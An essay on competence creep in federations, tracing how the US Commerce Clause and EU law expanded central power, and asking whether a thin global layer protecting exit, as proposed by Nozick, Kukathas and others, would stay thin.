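# Competence creep in federations, and whether a thin global layer would stay thin

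## What are competence creep and a thin global layer?

Competence creep is the growth of a central body's real authority beyond the powers its founding text appears to give it, without an open decision to transfer more power. In law, a "competence" is a subject on which a government or other body has authority to act, such as defence or schooling. The phrase comes from the study of the European Union, but the problem is general. States or provinces set up a common authority to do one thing, often to keep trade open among themselves, and a few generations later it decides many things, including some its founders had meant it to leave alone.

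The puzzle bears on a proposal for a thin global layer, a world authority with very few tasks, chiefly protecting people's freedom to leave the community they live in. The communities beneath it would settle their own moral questions, perhaps in ways their neighbours found shocking. The arrangement can last only if the layer stays thin. No such body exists, so the best evidence comes from federations and the EU. In a federation, members such as states or provinces keep some powers and hand others to a centre. The EU works like a federation in many respects, although its members are still sovereign countries.

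### Dividing power between a centre and its members

The EU has only conferred powers, meaning it may act on a subject only if its members have listed that subject in the founding treaties. It negotiates trade agreements, for example, because the members gave it trade policy. The members keep all other powers, known as residual powers, such as deciding how to organise hospitals. The Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution sets the same default for the American states. Vėlyvytė (2023), in *Competence creep in EU free movement case law*, argues that the boundary between EU and member powers is far more elastic in practice than the treaty wording suggests.

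Pre-emption occurs when a central law displaces members' laws on the same matter. For example, if Congress sets a national safety standard for a product and means it to be the only one, a state's own standard for that product no longer applies. Harmonisation replaces members' differing rules with a common one. *Competence Creep Revisited* (Garben, 2017) describes how EU legislators attempted this with a general ban on tobacco advertising, which the EU's Court of Justice later annulled. The members have ruled out harmonisation in some fields. In health and education, for instance, the EU may support and coordinate what its members do but may not use its powers in those fields to replace their laws.

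Subsidiarity is the principle that the centre should use a power it already has only where members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. For example, five countries along one river have a good case for a common rule on what factories may discharge into it, but each can set the opening hours of its own parks.

### What counts as creep

Vėlyvytė credits the term to Pollack's *Creeping Competence* (1994), which set out to explain how the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had spread into environmental policy, regional development and research. Weatherill's *Competence Creep and Competence Control* (2004) made the term common among lawyers.

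Writers define competence creep more or less broadly. In the narrowest sense, Garben notes, it means EU legislation in areas where the members conferred no specific power to legislate. In a wider sense it also includes court rulings, conditions on loans, non-binding targets and even agreements that governments make outside the EU's own institutions. The wider sense is better for judging a thin global layer, because a community can lose the choice over its schools through a judgment or a grant as well as through a statute.

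An open transfer of power, however large, is not competence creep. In 1913 the American states ratified the Sixteenth Amendment, which let Congress tax incomes without dividing the burden among the states by population. In 1992 the governments of the European Community signed the Maastricht Treaty, which committed most of them to a single currency. Both steps moved a great deal of power to the centre, but the text changed, the people responsible put their names to the change, and opponents knew what they were opposing. With creep, the text can stay the same while its practical meaning changes. Creep need not break the law. Garben thinks every form of EU creep is legal as the courts now read the treaties, and that the real objection is that parliaments have too little part in it.

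Some scholars dislike the term. Majone (2002) called the idea of inevitable centralisation in the EU "a myth" and warned that talk of creeping suggests a stealthy, continuous growth in the powers of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Majone did accept that the range of subjects had steadily widened, and argued that the nature of the new powers had changed. Pollack returned to the subject in *The End of Creeping Competence?* (2000) to check whether a political backlash in the 1990s had slowed the trend. In a 2022 speech that Vėlyvytė sets out to rebut, the president of the EU's Court of Justice said it was a myth that the Court had let the EU creep into areas of national power. So creep is best treated as a hypothesis about a particular body, which could turn out to be false.

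### The proposal

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner, Gandhi and a few dozen other very different people, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. If not, no single society can be utopia. But a "framework for utopias" could deserve the name, in which people found communities, join those that will admit them, and leave when they like.

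A further argument applies even if one kind of society is best for everyone. People and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to work out that society by reasoning alone, so it is better to use a filter, in which people try many communities, abandon or change the ones they find lacking, and copy the ones that flourish.

Nozick was a libertarian, but his communities may ban books, restrict sexual behaviour or share all property. A small commune may even require residents to share their property or leave, which Nozick thinks a nation may not do. This is partly because members of a face-to-face community cannot avoid being confronted with conduct that offends them, whereas citizens of a nation mostly can. A central authority above the communities stops them from invading one another, settles the disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each individual's right to leave.

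Nozick asked how anyone would ensure that this authority "does, and does only, what it is supposed to do". He gave no answer, saying he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations, decentralisation and checks and balances. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but the case for the framework therefore depends on an institutional record that its best-known advocate did not examine.

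The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reached a similar picture from a different principle, freedom of association. Norton's (2021) review, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, describes this society as a sea with many small islands. The islands are associations that set and enforce their own rules, and the society as a whole is liberal because people can form islands and move between them. Freedom of association has value even for people who care little for freedom, since it lets them live by their conscience among others who share it. Kukathas is warier than Nozick of any authority at the top. *The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) describes competing and overlapping jurisdictions and rejects the picture of a free society as a hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities.

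The version that many people outside philosophy know is Scott Alexander's blog essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago, and like-minded groups found colonies there, each with its own charter: one for religious conservatives, one for social-justice activists, one for people who want to lose weight. A united government, UniGov, prevents war between the colonies and runs embassies where anyone can ask for a free ticket out. Alexander writes that UniGov "does very very little", though the essay also gives it duties concerning pollution, unwanted media, children and taxes. Quigley's *The Case for Place-Based Liberalism* proposes a similar but more moderate arrangement for the United States, in which towns and cities have more power and people keep their welfare benefits when they move.

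A thin global layer appeals to some people who think about advanced AI. Even if engineers build systems that reliably do what their users intend, people still have to decide what they should intend, and they disagree about values. Anyone who wants humans rather than machines to settle those questions has to deal with that disagreement. One group could decide for everyone, and a group with a large enough lead in AI might be able to impose its decision. Under a thin global layer, nobody would have to decide for everyone. Each community could direct its AI systems by its own values, people who found the result intolerable could go elsewhere, and a moral mistake in one place would not become a mistake everywhere.

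### Leaving a community and leaving the union

Exit and withdrawal are easy to confuse. Exit means a person leaving one community for another, such as a nurse moving from Texas to California. Withdrawal means a member leaving the union itself, as the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. Both look like safeguards against an overbearing authority, and both can operate in the same federation.

Under a thin global layer, a community's right to withdraw conflicts with its members' right to leave. The community most likely to withdraw is one that wants to stop its people from leaving, and once it withdraws, the central body's guarantee no longer covers them. If the founders allow withdrawal, people lose that guarantee where they need it most. If the founders forbid withdrawal, the central body must be able to hold an unwilling community in the union, which takes much more force than running embassies.

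### Four ways a thin layer could fail

Asking who actually decides the questions that the communities were supposed to decide is a better way to tell whether a layer has stayed thin than reading its founding text. The text will not show creep, because creep by definition goes beyond it. A layer can stop being thin in three ways, and it can also fail by doing too little.

1. Its legal powers grow. This may happen openly, by amendment, or quietly, through a vague clause. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU act where action is necessary to reach one of the treaties' objectives and the treaties have not provided the powers. Use of the clause requires unanimity among the governments, and Garben counts only about fourteen fairly inconspicuous acts under it since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, so a vague clause does not always lead to much. A world body with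 authority to do whatever is necessary to protect exit would have a clause of the same kind.

2. Its powers stay fixed, but its rulings settle members' choices. In the *Bosman* case of 1995, a footballer challenged transfer rules that hindered players from moving between clubs in different countries. Several governments objected that sport was a national matter. The Court of Justice replied that the case concerned the free movement of workers, which the treaty guaranteed, and football had to rebuild its transfer system. The EU had gained no new power to legislate on sport. The example is an uncomfortable one for a thin global layer, whose central task would also be to protect a freedom to move.

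3. Its money and standards steer members. Quigley cites the Common Core, a set of school standards that the US federal government encouraged states to adopt by means of spending incentives. States were free to refuse. But over a third of state revenue comes from the federal government, and freedom to refuse is worth less to a government that depends on the money. Standards can have a similar effect with no money attached. European governments reorganised their universities into bachelor's, master's and doctoral stages on the strength of two declarations that, as Garben points out, had no legal force at all.

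4. It is too weak to do its task. The layer stays thin, and people who want to leave their communities cannot.

Garben warns that limiting one form of competence creep can encourage another, because legislators who are barred from passing a law can still issue a recommendation or attach a condition to a loan. National governments sometimes welcome a decision from above because it spares them a fight at home, so creep does not always come from a centre seeking more power.

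*Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (Kukathas 2001), a published lecture, examines the tension between weakness and overreach. It imagines two societies with the same libertarian principles. In one, the Federation of Liberty, no community may use force against another that has not attacked it. Anyone who escapes an oppressive community may find refuge elsewhere, and nobody has to send them back. Outsiders may broadcast the news that life is different outside, but the community's rulers may jam the signal. Outsiders may not go in to fetch people out, though a captive may appoint agents to organise a rescue. Those agents have no right to inspect the premises to find out who else wants to be rescued, so people who cannot ask for help, or do not know that they can, stay where they are. Kukathas concludes that this might be "a federation of not much liberty at all".

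In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may intervene wherever a community holds people without their consent. Somebody must then decide what consent and liberty require. If each community decided for itself, the Union would turn back into the Federation, so one court must have final authority. Its standard would bind every province, and a province could no longer ban a drug or prescribe what schools teach unless the people affected had agreed. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture such a court, and people with dissenting moral standards to lose their way of life as an official view of freedom is imposed on them.

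A thin global layer would have to fall between these two societies. It would use force inside a community that had attacked nobody, which the Federation forbids. But it would do so only to let people leave, and the Union demands much more than that.

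## How did Congress's commerce power become so broad?

The US Constitution gives Congress a short list of powers, and a large share of modern federal law rests on one of them. The Commerce Clause, unamended since 1788, lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign countries, with Indian tribes and "among the several States". Congress's commerce power grew mainly through that last phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *The Power to Regulate Commerce* (2014) counts more than 700 provisions of federal law that refer to interstate or foreign commerce, on subjects including farming, civil rights, child support, abortion, gambling machines and endangered species. Congress would probably rely on the same clause to displace state laws on AI.

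In *Federalist, no. 45*, a January 1788 essay urging Americans to ratify the Constitution, Madison promised that federal powers would be "few and defined". They would mostly concern war, peace, negotiation and foreign trade, and the states would keep nearly everything that affected people's ordinary lives. He admitted that the power over commerce was new, but called it an addition "which few oppose, and from which no apprehensions are entertained".

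Madison thought the states were more likely to weaken the federal government than to be overpowered by it, because the members of earlier confederacies had tended to strip the centre of its powers. He was also reassured that state legislatures would choose the senators, that the states would employ far more officials than the federal government, and that Congress would probably seldom tax people inside the country. State and local governments still employ far more people, but two amendments ratified in 1913 let voters choose senators and opened the way to a large federal income tax.

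### Sugar, steamboats and child labour

The Supreme Court first interpreted the clause at length in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). New York had granted a monopoly over steamboats in its waters, but Thomas Gibbons was carrying passengers from New Jersey under a federal licence. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for Gibbons. He wrote that commerce is "intercourse", not only buying and selling, so it includes navigation. He read "among" the states to mean "intermingled with" them, so Congress could regulate that commerce after it crossed a state line and entered the interior.

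Marshall also held that trade wholly inside one state, which "does not extend to or affect other States", was for that state to regulate. He reasoned that the Constitution would not list some kinds of commerce if Congress could regulate every kind. Lawyers for and against broad federal power have quoted the opinion ever since. In the long run the word "affect" mattered more than the limit, because events in one state affected the others much more once railways joined them.

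Congress made little use of the commerce power for about sixty years. During that time, judges mostly used the clause to strike down state laws that obstructed interstate trade. Congress then passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 to regulate railways and the Sherman Act of 1890 to curb monopolies. The Court now had to decide how far Congress's power reached.

At first the Supreme Court read the commerce power narrowly. By 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company controlled every refinery in the country except one in Boston and four in Philadelphia. It then bought the four, which made about a third of the country's refined sugar, and the government sued. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), Chief Justice Melville Fuller accepted that the company had nearly complete control but let the purchases stand, because a monopoly in making sugar was not a monopoly in trading it. "Commerce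 succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it," he wrote. He quoted an earlier opinion to show that the opposite view was absurd. If Congress could regulate goods because their makers meant to sell them elsewhere, it could regulate every industry, down to the wheat grower of the Northwest who planted with an eye on prices in Chicago.

Child labour made the distinction harder to maintain. A 1916 Act barred a factory's goods from interstate commerce if, in the previous thirty days, it had employed children under fourteen, or had employed children of fourteen or fifteen at night, for more than eight hours a day, or for more than six days a week. A North Carolina father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill sued to block the Act. The government argued that no state could solve the problem alone. Whenever a state tried to limit child labour, its manufacturers protested that they could not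 compete with those in neighbouring states, and legislatures had dropped or delayed laws for that reason.

In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote that Congress had no general authority to equalise conditions between states, and that if it could do so by barring goods from interstate trade, the states would soon control nothing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied in dissent that indirect effects did not invalidate a law within Congress's express power.

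Day had to distinguish earlier cases in which the Court had let Congress ban the interstate transport of lottery tickets, impure food, liquor, and women for prostitution or "debauchery". In those cases, he argued, the transport itself helped to do the harm, whereas cotton cloth was harmless whoever had made it. So Congress was already using the commerce power to settle moral questions well before any court added up the effects of farmers' home-grown wheat. It needed only something that crossed a border, and a thin global layer would deal mainly with border crossings.

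The line between local and interstate matters was never as firm as the sugar and cotton cases suggest. In the *Shreveport Rate Cases* (1914), the Court let federal regulators override the rates Texas had set for rail journeys within the state, because the low local rates hurt merchants across the border in Louisiana.

### A question of degree

In 1935 and 1936 the Court struck down several of President Franklin Roosevelt's main responses to the Depression, some of them for exceeding the commerce power. Roosevelt won re-election in a landslide and in February 1937 asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices. The Senate eventually blocked the plan, but that April the Court changed direction in another five-to-four vote. Historians still argue about how much Roosevelt's threat influenced the change.

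In *National Labor Relations Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation* (1937), the Supreme Court considered whether a federal board could order one of the country's largest steelmakers to take back union members it had dismissed at a plant in Pennsylvania. Making steel is manufacture, so on Fuller's reasoning the board had no authority over it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes asked instead how a strike would affect interstate trade. Under the Court's test, Congress may control a local activity that has "a close and substantial relation to interstate commerce" if that control is essential or appropriate to protect the commerce from obstruction.

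Hughes warned that the power must not extend to effects so remote that it would "create a completely centralized government", but he called the question "necessarily one of degree". His test made more economic sense than the old distinction between production and commerce, but it was a much weaker limit. It is easy to tell a factory from a freight train, whereas nobody can say in advance how much effect is too much. That decision falls to the justices, who are federal officials nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

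Roosevelt had appointed most of the justices by 1941, when the Court decided *United States v. Darby*. Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber manufacturer, had paid workers less than the new federal minimum wage. The justices unanimously upheld the wage law and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* (2021) notes, overruled the child labour decision. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone described the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, as "but a truism".

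### One farmer's wheat

In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court then applied the doctrine to a small farm in Montgomery County, Ohio. Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry there and raised a little winter wheat each year. He usually sold some of the wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for his household and kept the rest for seed.

Federal law at the time kept wheat prices high by limiting supply. When the national supply exceeded a normal year's consumption and exports by more than 35 per cent, the Secretary of Agriculture had to announce a quota, which lapsed if more than a third of the farmers voting opposed it. In May 1941, 81 per cent voted in favour. They had good reason to, since farmers in the programme were getting about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents.

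Officials allotted Filburn 11.1 acres. He sowed 23. The extra 11.9 acres yielded 239 bushels, on which he owed a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in all, even if he sold none of the wheat. Filburn objected that growing and eating wheat were local activities and not commerce. Justice Robert Jackson conceded that the Court had never let Congress regulate production when the producer meant none of it for interstate trade. He then reasoned, in effect, as follows:

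1. Wheat has a large national market. Sixteen states usually grew more than they needed, while 32 states and the District of Columbia grew less and bought from the others.

2. Earlier cases had established that the power to regulate commerce includes the power to regulate prices.

3. Congress can raise the price of wheat by limiting the supply or by keeping up the demand.

4. Wheat that stays on the farm can undermine both efforts. If prices rise, the farmer may decide to sell it, which adds to supply. If he never sells it, it meets a need that he would otherwise have met by buying wheat, which reduces demand.

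5. The quantities were large. Use of wheat on the farms that grew it varied by more than 20 per cent of average production, which made it the least stable part of national consumption.

6. Filburn's own wheat was a trivial amount. But the amount that counted was his wheat "taken together with that of many others similarly situated", which was far from trivial.

7. Home-grown wheat as a whole therefore had a substantial effect on interstate commerce, and Congress could regulate each farmer's part of it, even if his activity was local and was not itself commerce.

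The economics is sound. The sixth step is aggregation, which means judging a local act by the combined effect of all acts like it. Jackson had precedents involving small manufacturers who sold goods across state lines, and he extended them to a man who might sell nothing. Under aggregation, a person can no longer argue that an act is too small to matter. Almost every act is one of many, so the outcome of a case depends largely on which acts are counted as alike.

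The fourth step should worry anyone who hopes that communities could live apart by their own rules. Filburn affected the market by growing wheat that he would otherwise have bought. On the same reasoning, a commune that grows all its own food affects the market too, because it lowers demand for the food that others sell.

The government also had a practical reason for counting wheat that nobody sold. Its lawyers argued, according to a classroom text on the case from USC, that officials could not watch the sales of more than a million growers but could easily find out how many acres each had planted. The law therefore regulated more farming than its purpose strictly required, because that made it easier to enforce.

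Jackson left questions of fairness to Congress, which had shown some restraint by exempting farms with fifteen acres of wheat or less. He noted in a footnote that the other large wheat exporters, Argentina, Australia and Canada, were also federations whose national governments regulated wheat. The wheat market may have influenced the American result more than the wording of the Commerce Clause did.

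### How the power reached segregation

In 1964 Congress applied the same reasoning to a moral question, racial discrimination. The Civil Rights Act barred hotels and restaurants from turning people away because of their race. The obvious basis for such a law was the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. But the Court had held in 1883 that the amendment restrained state governments and not private owners, so the drafters relied mainly on the commerce power.

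The Heart of Atlanta Motel had 216 rooms near two interstate highways, drew about three-quarters of its guests from other states, and refused Black guests. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*, Justice Tom Clark pointed to evidence that Black travellers often could not find a room, and that this discouraged them from travelling. He concluded that Congress could remove this obstacle to interstate commerce, even though it also considered discrimination a moral wrong.

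*Katzenbach v. McClung*, decided the same day, involved a business with a weaker link to interstate commerce. Ollie's Barbecue in Birmingham, Alabama, served white customers at its tables but made Black customers take their food away. Nobody showed that interstate travellers ate there. But the restaurant had bought about $150,000 worth of food in the previous year, and 46 per cent of that was meat that a local supplier had obtained from outside the state. Citing *Wickard*, Clark reasoned that one restaurant's purchases hardly mattered, but that discrimination by all such restaurants reduced the amount of food that moved between states. Both decisions were unanimous.

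The point about the meat was true, but it was hardly why Congress had acted. Justice William Douglas voted with the majority but wanted to rest the decision on the Fourteenth Amendment. He thought that freedom from racial discrimination, like the right to travel between states, deserved a firmer basis than the movement of cattle and coal.

Critics of the broader commerce power have to account for what it achieved here. Southern states had imposed or protected segregation for decades and had kept most Black citizens from voting, so those citizens had no remedy in state politics. They could leave, and about six million Black Southerners moved to other parts of the country between the 1910s and 1970, but segregation lasted through most of that migration. Leaving could mean losing their homes, their work and the company of their relatives, and it did little for those who stayed. If Congress had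 been limited to the powers Madison described, it would have had to leave segregated restaurants to the states.

People who favour a narrow centre can answer that this protection did not require creep. The states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment openly, and if the Court had read it more generously in 1883, Congress would not have needed an argument about barbecue meat. That answer is good but incomplete, because members that oppress people will rarely consent to a power that would stop them. Most of the defeated Southern states ratified the amendment only after Congress had made it a condition of regaining their seats there, while federal troops occupied them.

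A second answer is that a strong centre helps oppressed people only when it takes their side. In 1850 Congress passed a law that forced free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. The broad commerce power is also available whichever side Congress takes. Congress used it to desegregate restaurants in Birmingham, and in 2003 relied on it to ban one method of abortion in every state, including those that allowed it.

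The founders of a thin global layer would therefore have to decide in advance which wrongs, besides blocking exit, the layer may correct. If they list none, people with an urgent moral case will look for another clause to justify action, as the drafters of the Civil Rights Act did with the commerce clause in 1964.

### The limits since 1995

From 1937 until *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down no federal law purely for exceeding the commerce power. In that case, a student in San Antonio had carried a handgun into his high school, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against possessing guns near schools. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and deters travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. Each link is plausible, but Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that the same reasoning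 would let Congress regulate anything he could think of, including family law and what schools teach.

The Court sorted the commerce power into three categories in a five-to-four decision. Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and telephone networks. It may protect vehicles, people and goods moving through those channels. It may also regulate local activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. The majority held that carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity and declined to extend the third category to cover it.

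Congress easily got around the new limit. It amended the law to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, and the Congressional Research Service reports that lower courts have generally upheld the new version. Most guns have crossed a state line at some point, so this small change restored nearly all of the law's reach.

*United States v. Morrison* (2000) concerned a federal right to sue over violence motivated by the victim's gender. This time Congress had gathered extensive evidence of the costs to the economy. The Court, again by five to four, held that such violence was not economic activity and declined to aggregate its effects. It also said that judges, not Congress, had the final say on whether those effects were enough. The ruling protected the states from federal power, but thirty-six of them had filed a brief supporting the law.

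*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) then weakened both precedents. Federal agents had destroyed six marijuana plants that Diane Monson grew at home to treat back pain, on a doctor's advice and lawfully under California law. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued. An appeals court sided with them by defining the activity narrowly, as growing and using marijuana at home for medical purposes, without selling it and in line with state law. Justice John Paul Stevens rejected that definition in his majority opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service. He reasoned that home-grown marijuana was as hard to tell apart from marketed marijuana as Filburn's wheat had been from marketed wheat. Judges only had to ask whether Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking that home use affected the national market, and Stevens concluded that an exemption could leave a "gaping hole" in federal drug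 law.

*Raich* showed Congress how to avoid the limits in *Lopez* and *Morrison* without overruling either case. "Economic" activity now included growing a plant for one's own use. Congress, not the patients, defined the class of acts whose effects would be added up. Congress could also regulate a local act as part of a large regulatory scheme, even if it might not have been able to regulate that act in a separate law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that this gave Congress a perverse incentive to write broader laws.

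The practical effect was smaller than the legal one, and Congress has more authority over medical marijuana than it uses. Most states now allow medical use, and federal agents seldom pursue individual patients.

*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) set a firmer limit. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance. The government argued that nearly everyone needs medical care eventually, and that people without insurance pass their costs on to others. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that a power to regulate commerce presupposes some commerce to regulate. He reasoned that if Congress could make people buy insurance because not buying it affected the market, it could make them buy almost anything. Filburn, by contrast, could have avoided the penalty by planting less. The insurance requirement still survived, because a different majority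 upheld the payment for going without insurance as a tax.

### Conditional grants

Congress can also pay states to do what it may not be able to order. In *Gibbons*, Marshall wrote that Congress could not tax for purposes "within the exclusive province of the States". But the Constitution lets Congress tax to provide for the "general welfare", and in 1936 the Court agreed that this covered spending on subjects outside Congress's other powers. The Sixteenth Amendment supplied much of the money for this spending, and it expanded federal power much more openly than the spending did.

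*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) shows how such grants work. South Dakota let people buy weak beer at nineteen. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, had left the states broad authority over alcohol, and Congress may have had no power to set a drinking age itself. Instead it told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 per cent of federal highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21. The Court upheld the condition 7–2. Conditions on grants must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, and not require states to violate the Constitution. Rehnquist, who later wrote *Lopez*, found that the condition met all these requirements, because young people who drove to places with lower drinking ages made the roads more dangerous. By 1988 every state had set its drinking age at 21, although none was legally required to.

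Rehnquist added that an offer might be so large as to amount to compulsion, and in 2012 the Court found such an offer for the first time. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. Seven justices called that coercion. South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget over the drinking age, whereas an average state stood to lose more than a tenth of its budget over Medicaid. Nobody knows where the limit lies between those two figures.

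Grants also did much to advance civil rights. In 1964, ten years after the Court ruled against segregated schools, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Congress barred discrimination that year in programmes that received federal money, and in 1965 it greatly increased its aid to schools. By 1968 the share had risen to about a third. Tougher court orders helped, but school boards that had resisted judges for a decade now also risked losing federal money.

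### Creep, or a fair reading?

Those who call this creep argue that if the commerce power covers nearly everything, the other items on the Constitution's list of congressional powers were unnecessary. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Commerce Among the States*, Justice Clarence Thomas takes "commerce" in its founding-era sense to mean trade, which excludes farming and manufacturing. Madison later described the interstate part of the clause as mainly a safeguard against injustice between the states, not a tool for the federal government's positive purposes.

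Their most telling evidence comes from later history. In 1919 supporters of a national ban on alcohol thought they needed a constitutional amendment, and they got one. In 1970 Congress banned marijuana nationwide by ordinary statute. After the Court blocked its child labour laws, Congress sent the states an amendment in 1924 to let it regulate child labour. Twenty-eight states ratified it, eight too few, but the Court later allowed Congress the same power in *Darby* without an amendment.

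Defenders of the modern doctrine reply that the same text covers more because the economy changed. Marshall had left to the states only the commerce that did not affect other states, and very little commerce fits that description in a country with railways, national brands and a single wheat price. Scholars also dispute the narrow definition of "commerce". Grant Nelson and Robert Pushaw think it covered any market-based activity, and Jack Balkin thinks it covered social as well as economic dealings between people. The states had shown that they could not deal with child labour separately while their factories competed. Voters could have elected a different Congress, which was the remedy Marshall named, but in 1936 they re-elected the supporters of federal action by a huge margin.

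The defence works well for steel strikes and factory wages. It also works for Filburn's wheat, if one accepts that a national price makes every grower part of a national market. It is much less convincing for six marijuana plants in California, and it cannot explain why the child labour amendment seemed necessary. An election victory is also a weaker form of consent than an amendment, because a national majority can win an election without the agreement of the states that lose power. The later growth was therefore creep by the definition used here, even though much of it was popular and some was overdue.

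Each decision that broadened the commerce power built on an earlier one, and most of the judges had respectable reasons, so the expansion did not require bad faith. Once the judges measured the power by effects on other states, its reach grew with every railway, motorway and telephone line that connected the states, and the states never had a vote on that growth.

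## How did a common market come to judge national values?

When six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1957, they agreed to abolish customs duties among themselves, run a common farm policy, and let goods, workers, services and capital cross their borders. On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice of its successor, the EU, held that a Hungarian law restricting what children could see about homosexuality violated human dignity and the EU's founding values. Some of this change came from explicit treaty amendments. Much of the rest came from judges and ministers who were trying to make the common market work. For about twenty years of that period, any government could have vetoed new laws.

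### Treaty rules in national courts

A treaty normally binds governments. If a government breaks it, a citizen can do little unless national law provides a remedy. The Court of Justice departed from this in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963). Dutch customs had charged a Dutch firm a duty of 8 per cent on a chemical imported from Germany. The rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty took effect, and the treaty forbade increases. The Dutch and Belgian governments argued that only Dutch constitutional law could settle whether the firm could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court. The Court replied that the treaty had created a new legal order, which gave rights to individuals as well as duties to governments. Under this principle, known as direct effect, people can enforce a European rule in their national courts if it is clear and complete enough.

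*Costa v ENEL* (1964) dealt with conflicts between national and European law. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised, and he refused to pay a small bill from the new state supplier. Italy argued that its judges had to apply the nationalisation statute because it was newer than the statute approving the treaty. The Court held that no member could override the treaty with a later law of its own, a principle lawyers call primacy. The treaty had no clause saying this, unlike the US Constitution.

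Weiler explains in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991) that the two doctrines were much more powerful together. When a government broke a European rule, its own citizens could now sue it in national courts instead of leaving the matter to slow talks between governments, and the number of such cases grew quickly. Member states could no longer stay in the Community while ignoring rules they disliked, as members of international organisations commonly can. The Court also made itself the only body that could declare a European law invalid for exceeding the Community's powers. Weiler points out that this was open to question, because how much power a country has given away also depends on its own constitution.

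The German and Italian constitutions protect basic rights, and judges in those countries wanted some guarantee before they would put European regulations above those rights. The 1957 treaty contained no bill of rights, but from 1969 the Court announced that it would check European laws against fundamental rights, which it drew from the members' constitutional traditions and from human rights treaties they had signed.

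European fundamental rights began as a restraint on the centre. By 1991, Weiler reports, the Commission was pressing the Court to apply them to the members' own laws too, with mixed success. That June, in the *ERT* case about a Greek broadcasting monopoly, the Court held that a member's justification for restricting free movement must respect fundamental rights. The EU later wrote the rights down in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has been binding since 2009 and applies to members only when they are implementing EU law. The European founders had not provided a bill of rights, so leaving one out of a thin global layer might not keep that layer out of moral questions.

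### Why governments with vetoes let the limits go

Weiler notes that in the 1960s lawyers thought the Community was becoming more like a federal state, while political scientists thought it was becoming less like one. He argues that both were right and that the legal change caused the political one. Once European rules really bound the members, governments insisted on controlling how those rules were made. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle of France boycotted Community meetings, partly to prevent a planned move to majority voting. The Luxembourg Accord, which ended the boycott in January 1966, meant in practice that any government could block a decision.

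With their vetoes secure, governments worried less about which subjects the Community acted on. At first they rarely used the gap-filling clause that is now Article 352. In 1968 they thought they needed it even to set rules for valuing imports, although a customs union was the core of the project. At a Paris summit in October 1972, however, they decided to make full use of the clause. Over the next decade the Community moved into environmental policy, consumer protection, energy and research, and sent emergency food aid to countries with which it had no special ties.

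The clause required a connection with the common market, and Weiler could not see how food aid had one. He joked that this reading would extend the clause to defence, because a market can hardly function under enemy occupation. He concluded that the Community could by then, in principle, act on any subject. He knew of no case in which the Court had struck down a European law because the Community lacked power over the subject.

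The Community's powers grew partly because national governments had little reason to object. Each government controlled every proposal from the first draft to its implementation, so they saw the Community as a tool rather than a rival. Acting through the Community also let ministers avoid some scrutiny from their national parliaments. A government that had voted for a law was unlikely to ask the Court to annul it.

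Weiler thought unanimity was not a sufficient safeguard, because a government is not the same as the state it represents. Limits on central power also protect parliaments, minorities and future governments, none of which vote when ministers meet. The same problem would arise if a world authority's powers could grow only with the agreement of every community's leaders. That rule would protect the leaders, who might have their own reasons for agreeing.

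Even without a vague clause, rules on free movement reached subjects that members had kept for themselves. Donato Casagrande, the son of Italian migrant workers, had lived in Munich all his life. Bavaria paid monthly grants to pupils from poorer families but excluded most foreigners, including him. A European regulation entitled migrant workers' children to attend school on the same terms as nationals. The Bavarian public prosecutor argued that grants were education policy, over which the Community had no power. In 1974 the Court agreed that education was not as such a Community subject, but ruled for Casagrande because the Community could use its power over free movement even where this affected education. Weiler calls this process absorption. Bavaria could no longer decide for itself which pupils to support, although the Community still had no power to design a school system.

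### Majority voting

By the mid-1980s unanimity had become a serious obstacle to common standards. The Community had grown from six members to twelve, and governments hesitated to agree on standards they could not later change without everyone's consent. If all twelve agreed on a limit for lead in petrol, for example, none could then lower it alone.

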